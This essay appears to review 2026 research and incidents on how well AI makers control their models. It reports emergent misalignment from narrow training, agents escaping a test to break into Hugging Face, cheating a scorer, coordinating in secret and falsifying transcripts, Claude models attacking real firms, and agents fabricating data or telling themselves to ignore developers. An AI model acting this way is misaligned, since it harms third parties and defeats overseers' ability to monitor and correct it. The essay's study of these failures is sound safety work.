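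OpenAI's researchers confirmed the effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and again found misalignment in many fields. This makes the result more relevant to makers, who might accidentally reward wrong answers that their graders don't recognise.

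Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, some of them villains. Making a villainous character more active is an easy way for the model to get better at giving bad advice, but this also brings out the character's other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening single features in four models whose parameters are public produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent.

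Later studies give reasons not to generalise too quickly from GPT-4o. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items from outside each dataset's subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

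Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on matching harmless data hardly changed. The two newest models were the most resistant, but this may not mean that makers have solved the problem, because the training method changed only part of each model. In Qwen3.8-27B, it missed much of the machinery that combines information from different tokens. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its bad answers.

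In this benchmark, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but it increased discrimination. A maker relying on those eight questions would have missed the increase.

The control used to interpret the original result did not always replicate either. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B and found that insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, while the same code framed as educational led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent. If the model were responding mainly to bad intentions, the educational version should have led to fewer misaligned answers. It is well established that narrow training can have broad effects, but the reason is less certain, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions.

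### Attempts to confine the lesson

Makers need to know whether a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules, which set how the size of training steps changes over time, on one model and one subject. None improved alignment elsewhere without weakening the model's learning of the narrow task. In another experiment, Nadaf blocked the internal patterns associated with reckless characters throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour.

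In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction seems to have accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not have to adopt it as a general habit. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code similarly prevented most of the emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code.

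The trick works only if the instruction describes the unwanted trait, which may help explain the goblins. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt called for playful language but did not mention creatures, so the model had little reason to associate goblins with that prompt alone. This is a guess, and the reuse of old answers as training data may be a sufficient explanation.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remedies remove bad behaviour or just make it harder to find. They asked the models the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data. The cue might be a sea-related topic for a model trained on poisonous fish recipes, or a request to format the answer as code.

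| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
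| GPT-4.1, insecure code framed as educational | Near zero | 7.1% |

Diluting the bad data with good data made the model look safe on ordinary questions, but most of the problem remained when the cue was present. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly.

Even with Tan's trick, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction behaved well without a system prompt but gave many misaligned answers under some harmless ones. A prompt with an especially bad effect encouraged the model to speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct. It had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code. For Grok, this means that nobody can judge the effect of an instruction to be politically incorrect by its wording alone. The same sentence may be harmless in one model and trigger misaligned answers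 in another, depending on training that the prompt's author may know nothing about.

### Do such cases show that makers have little control?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, argues in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that companies grow their models by automated training instead of designing them. It says developers therefore cannot fix the root cause when something goes wrong and can only patch local problems by trial and error. Its leading example is Grok. According to the memo, Musk said that he had adjusted the system prompt without success and that the problem lay in the underlying model.

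The memo lists many other examples, though not the goblins or the April update. Users can get every model to misbehave with the right text, often within hours of its release. ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions. In artificial tests, models from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets to avoid being replaced or to reach a goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming problems by faking the tests, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated where it was harder to spot. Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

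Some of these examples support the conclusion better than others. Hostile users defeated Microsoft's Tay too, and they can defeat a maker that understands its own model. Researchers built the blackmail scenarios to leave a model few other ways of reaching its goal. The cheating on programming problems is stronger evidence, because it happened in ordinary use and the maker clearly did not want it. Models' ability to recognize tests may be the most worrying example, since it would undermine the measurements a maker needs to correct everything else.

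A more optimistic reading is that the makers found out what had gone wrong and dealt with it. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account of the flattery to a good postmortem of a technical outage. The goblin investigation is better still, because OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward by comparing outputs and scores, without a general explanation of how the model works. This contradicts MIRI's claim that developers can't get at root causes. Wang and colleagues restored a model trained on insecure code to almost perfect behaviour with about 120 examples of secure code.

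But some of these repairs did not fully work. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was still too flattering, and GPT-5.5 had more goblins in its output than its predecessor. Quick retraining may also be less effective than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40 good examples seemed to correct a model trained on risky financial advice. However, the good answers happened to be much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not sufficiently "solved alignment and monitoring" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

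Both sides also argue from a biased sample. MIRI collected failures, and nobody keeps a matching list of changes that worked as intended. The optimists can cite only faults that somebody noticed, and these were unusually easy to notice. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and Grok called itself MechaHitler in public. If an update had made ChatGPT's pension advice slightly worse, users would not have mocked it on X, and OpenAI might never have looked for a cause.

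The cases show that makers are bad at confining a change to the behaviour they mean to alter, which is a narrower claim than MIRI's. Better records could settle more of the dispute. Before each update, a maker could write down which behaviours it expects to change and which to stay the same, then measure both and publish the results, including those for updates where nothing went wrong. MIRI's view would gain support if unexpected changes remained common, if users kept finding them before the makers did, or if old faults returned in new models. The optimists' view would gain support if makers usually predicted the side effects correctly and their repairs still worked when tested with the kinds of cue that Dubiński and colleagues used. OpenAI reported that it had made about five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and Altman said a couple of them made it too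 flattering. That is a poor record, but five updates to one model are far too few to settle the dispute.

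## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

ChatGPT's flattery and goblins reached people as text, which a user could ignore. An AI agent also produces text, but some of it is commands. Software runs each command on a computer and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. This can go on for hours without anyone reading the output, so a command could delete a customer's records before a person sees the mistake.

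Checking each command separately is also not enough, because permitted actions can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent allowed to open a customer list and send email could email the list to a stranger. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after such problems and concluded that a monitor must also check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

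In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a secret answer called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

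The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents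 discussed with one another. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating when they attacked Hugging Face. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, and they attacked largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

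In another example of Goodhart's law, the agents pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses. Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found that agents had earned reward during training by getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and did so more often as one of the training runs went on.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. At that time, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI's staff connected that activity to the intrusion.

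The detection lag is the time between the start of unintended output and the maker's learning of it. Here it was nine days if the output in question is the intrusion, which began on July 11, and twelve if it is the agents' return to the internet on July 8. But OpenAI had earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.
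- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise how significant the messages were. So one part of the company knew of the behaviour weeks before the people who most needed to know. In the control loop described earlier, sensing worked on June 27 but deciding failed. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test, and by July 23 it had shut down the models in the family mainly responsible. The loss of control was temporary. A restart after July 5 with better monitoring might have prevented the worst of it.

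The agents also tried to alter records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be about different records. In the cases both describe, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but a person investigating later could have read the same false entry.

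### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January, about seven months after it happened. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

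All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that they were simulated |
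| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records at a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

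In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets in the belief that they were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The new explanation came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed single results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding hours of work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real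 system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret such evidence, but discounted it when taking it seriously would have meant giving up the task.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and has not found a single cause in the model's training. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

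Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### OpenAI's September disclosures

In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written to other organisations' websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

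It published them on September 16 with six more cases, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
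- A model that could not find some company earnings looked for other people's exposed access keys, then made the figures up.
- On two occasions, models uploaded task material to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training exercises used an internal service to trade requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, although their instructions restricted them to local files.

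These six behaviours are much less serious than the break-in, and most look like shortcuts. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest case happened in October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest one, which would be more troubling than the behaviours themselves.

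### Did the systems outrun their makers, or was the engineering poor?

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee said that models had broken out of test environments before and that nobody could patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do." The agents in July did use flaws that even the software's developer had not known about. On this reading, the models had become better at finding weaknesses than the people who built the barriers were at removing them.

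Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, disagrees. She told Booth that such environments are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. If OpenAI had run its test without one, the agents' skill would have mattered much less.

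The dates support Khlaaf. OpenAI might reasonably have failed to foresee the first breakout, but by July 8 its staff had already seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. The company also had protections that it did not use in these tests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents running with the instructions and tools of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, showed less than 1 percent of their earlier tendency to attack systems outside the task. The employee told Booth that OpenAI did not monitor models under test by default, although it carefully monitored the agents its staff used in Codex.

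Khlaaf's objection is weaker for agents outside a test, because many useful tasks require the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A faulty seal on the test environment therefore can't have been the problem.

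The break-in also weakens the case for external limits, such as a cap on the refunds an agent can issue, because such a cap holds only if the agent cannot change the software that enforces it. A maker can still rely on such limits, but it needs several that fail independently and must assume that a capable agent may test each one.

Anthropic's findings show that both readings can be true of the same event. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolating them was ordinary engineering, and the models did not have to break out. But a model that took the evidence seriously would have stopped, and Anthropic found that in three of the four cases Claude did not give it enough weight or did not ask whether it had permission. TechSpot quotes Anthropic blaming a "failure of operational security" and conceding that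 its models are not "perfectly aligned". OpenAI's Kai Chen similarly told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents resulted from "a combination" of weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress.

Korinek's point about performance applies to OpenAI's agents, which found weaknesses that people had missed. His point about opacity explains little of that incident, since the agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized". The problem was that nobody was reading what they wrote. The Mythos 5 case is a better example of opacity, because Anthropic read the model's reasoning and still misunderstood why it had acted.

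### What "weakly plausible" means

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of whether AI systems have the properties that could make them escape their developers' control, and rated some studies for more than one property. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study actually measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority choice became the rating.

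A single "insufficient" score made the finding speculative. If most scores were "caution", the study made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its finding. If most were "reasonable", it made the property highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then combined the studies of each property.

| Property | Ratings | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously toward goals | 3 | Weakly plausible |
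| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative |
| Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Earning reward by unintended means | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing its own situation, such as being in a test | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Deceiving people strategically | 7 | Weakly plausible |

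Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" because no property reached "highly plausible". The label grades the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. If one careless trial suggests that a drug damages the liver, the evidence is weak whether the drug harms one patient in a thousand or one in three. More studies of the same quality don't raise the grade, so seven studies of deception get the same label as a single study of mistaken goals. Uuk and colleagues also have no model of how the eight properties combine, so they could not have calculated a probability for loss of control from them.

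The studies' most common weakness was their artificial conditions. None scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

Their review is out of date, as they acknowledge, because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, about a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. At the doubling rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year.

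The 2026 incidents provide some of the missing realism, because the agents acted against real companies and nobody had scripted the attacks. They are strong evidence that models can work autonomously for days and pursue reward by unintended means. They are more limited evidence of deception, because the agents that falsified records were trying to fool a scorer. Anthropic's cases add no evidence that models resist shutdown, since the company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, which is closer to the power-seeking that concerns Uuk and colleagues.

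The incidents don't establish a probability of harm either, because the measured rates differ widely. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among about 141,000, or about one in 23,500. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had conflicting signs of whether its surroundings were real, and there was no permitted solution. When Anthropic's researchers recreated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

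## Testing whether outputs follow the maker's changes

Anthropic learned more about Claude Mythos 5 by changing the evidence the model saw and recording what it did than by reading the reasons it gave. Any maker can test its control over an AI's output in a similar way, by changing something and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### The steering test

A steering test starts with a written goal that sets a target number, a tolerance, a deadline and limits on side effects. The maker then changes one thing it controls and measures how far the output shifts, what else shifts, how long the shift takes and whether it lasts.

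Suppose a chatbot's answers average 300 words, and its maker wants 200, give or take 15, within a week. The maker also decides in advance that accuracy on a fixed set of 1,000 questions may fall by no more than 2 percentage points, and that at least 93 percent of answers about medicines must still include any necessary warning. Its lever is a new line in the system prompt. Staff get these results:

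| Measurement | Before | After a day | After a week | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 300 words | 260 words | 220 words | 270 words |
| Correct answers | 90% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Medicine answers with the necessary warning | 95% | 88% | 80% | 91% |

- **Distance.** The average fell by 80 of the 100 words requested, so the maker missed its goal, though not by much.
- **Side effects.** Accuracy hardly changed, and a drop of one point on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. But one medicine answer in five now lacks a warning it needs, which is a worse problem than long answers.
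- **Time.** Half of the change came within a day. The rest took up to a week because the new line applied only to new conversations and many users were continuing old ones.
- **Persistence.** In the sixth week the maker updated the model, and the new version responded less to the same line. Only 30 of the 80 words' reduction remained.

Staff need to know how large a difference chance could produce. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words and staff sample 1,000 answers each time, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 150 × √(2/1,000), or about 7 words. A fall of 80 words is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily produce a fall of 8.

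Two further checks take little effort. Staff can remove the line and see whether the answers get longer again. If they don't, something else shortened them, such as users asking simpler questions. Staff can also ask for 250 words instead of 200. If the answers average 220 words either way, the maker can shorten them but can't choose their length.

A failed test shows only that one lever did not reach the goal. The maker in the example could still retrain the model.

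### Steering experiments on language and image models

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured distance and side effects together. They asked language models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of these qualities, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. Two ratios describe the result:

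miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = distance moved sideways / total distance moved

For example, a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.30 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises difficulty by 0.20 and formality by 0.15. Miscalibration is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. The text has moved √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 in total, so orthogonality is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60.

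Over 2,048 requests, the model with the fewest side effects, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, which means the text moved slightly further sideways than in the requested direction. Some of this sideways movement comes from changing the requested qualities in the wrong proportions, such as adding too much formality and too little length. But the model also tended to make texts more formal when the request mentioned only difficulty, and it did worse when asked for harder but less formal text. Larger models were better at judging how far to move, but they had almost as many side effects as smaller ones.

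Chang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects. Picking the best of many attempts helped, but progress was slow and took a lot of computation. They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on requests about difficulty and formality alone. Its average miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29, while orthogonality hardly changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16. When they rewarded only the absence of side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.03 but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which is worse than the score for leaving the text alone. The untrained model had already copied 13 percent of the texts unchanged, which is an easy way to avoid side effects. A maker therefore has to measure both quantities, because a control that changes nothing also has no side effects.

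A model may also be able to produce an output that people can't get from it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, showed people an image from one of ten image models and gave them five attempts to recreate it by prompting the same model. Although the model had already produced that image, other people judged 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the original than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

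Even some of that improvement was luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without information about the goal image. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52 percent of the improvement that people did. A maker should run a similar control in its steering tests. If random edits to a system prompt shorten answers about as much as the edit designed to shorten them, the design explains little of the effect.

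The problem may lie in the method of control rather than in the model. In a later experiment with an older image model, Vafa and colleagues let people choose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting the prompt, and the images improved more than twice as much.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, told each model the requested score and the score its story had received, and asked again, for up to five turns. They allowed an error of 0.1. Without examples in the first request, none of the models could reach every level of formality from at least 90 percent of the opening messages. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot the requested score despite this feedback.

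Control also varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and text of a given length. When Cheng and colleagues asked image models for up to 20 objects, the best model's typical error was about 3.5 objects, and they could not control colour saturation with any model. Showing that a company can control the length of its chatbot's answers therefore doesn't show that it can control their tone.

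These experiments mostly tried to steer the models with prompts, and the models were small or are now well over a year old. So the experiments are weak evidence about how well the leading companies control their newest models. But the same methods would work on those models, and the companies could publish the results.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Across 67 behaviours in three models, they found that side effects were common and often one-way, meaning that strengthening one behaviour changed another but not the reverse. They could largely predict these effects before steering the model. Such forecasts would help a maker choose what else to measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a standard set of checks for steering methods,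 covering language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability.

### Comparison groups

Comparing answers before and after a change can mislead. If the maker in the example had added its new line during school exams, the questions would have changed along with the answers. Companies avoid this problem with A/B tests, which run both versions at once on randomly chosen users. They can also keep a small group, called a holdback, on the old version for months or years, as Twitter did with its chronological timeline.

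A holdback, a group of users kept on the original version, can reveal slow drift. Suppose each of six updates lowers the share of correct answers by 0.3 percentage points. The A/B tests of the six updates might all miss a change that small, but after the sixth update the holdback's share of correct answers would be 1.8 points higher than everyone else's.

A comparison's usefulness depends on what the company measures. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with a flattering model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. A company that relied on an A/B test of approval and return visits would have chosen the flattering model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

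Users' approval can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

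A company that tested approval for a day would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions a month later. If its goal was to be helpful, it would also have measured the wrong thing. People did not find the warm versions more helpful overall, and their helpfulness ratings stayed stable throughout the month, so asking about helpfulness could have shown on the first day that warmth made little difference.

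Engagement shows a similar pattern on some platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, but the experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, for example, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95 percent of cases.

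The exceptions often involve the quality of content:

- Facebook removed some of the quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. After two years they were less active than other users.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered by three months.
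- Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some people. At first they put more effort into refining their searches, which can look like engagement, and then they gradually came back less often.

The experts compared early engagement with later engagement, so their reassurance applies to the companies' own measures. A company that wants its users to be well informed could see engagement rise after two weeks and remain higher after two years while those users became steadily worse informed.

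Even a test of whether users stay can give the wrong answer, as *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows with a mathematical model. In an invented example, 100 regular users and 100 casual users join a service each month. If a share r of a group stays from one month to the next, the group's size settles at 100/(1 − r).

| | Regulars who stay each month | Casual users who stay each month | Users kept in the test month | Users in the long run |
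|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| New version | 88% | 65% | 1,010 | 1,119 |

The new version wins the test because it keeps ten more users. But the service loses more than it gains in the long run, because each regular who leaves would probably have stayed for many more months, while most of the extra casual users will soon leave. A company could spot the problem within a month by looking at regulars and casual users separately.

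Comparison groups also miss effects that spread between people, such as the shift to negative posts that a Polish political party blamed on Facebook's 2018 change. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds measured the effects on viewers but not on the people who wrote the posts.

### Sampling for rare failures

A comparison group of a few thousand people may never see a failure that happens once in a million answers. A maker can run its own tests, and if they find no failures, a short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be.

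Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier limit of 3 in 10,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, so a system that produces a billion outputs a day could still have up to about a million failures a day. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

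The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. A hundred answers to each of 30 prompts also make 3,000 tests, but they provide good evidence about only those 30 prompts. Testing many prompts once each can miss failures that a prompt causes only some of the time, because a language model's answers are partly random.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

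Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that, and corrected for the difference. Each harmful answer x counts not as 1 but as

weight = P(x from the original model) / P(x from the unsafe version)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Each appearance in samples from the unsafe version counts as 1/1,000, the ratio of the two rates. In 500 of these samples, the answer appears about 50 times, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95 percent chance of not seeing the answer.

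In their experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A maker can use it more easily than an outsider because it requires the model's token probabilities and a way to make the unsafe version. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the unsafe version. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

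### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The methods above estimate the risk from prompts the maker already has. Users will write billions more, and some will be worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how bad the worst of them will be.

They start with the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which is the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular bad output. For a specific sentence, a maker can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the sentence never appears in a test. Jones and colleagues then look at how the worst prompt gets worse as the sample of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

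−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is two thirds:

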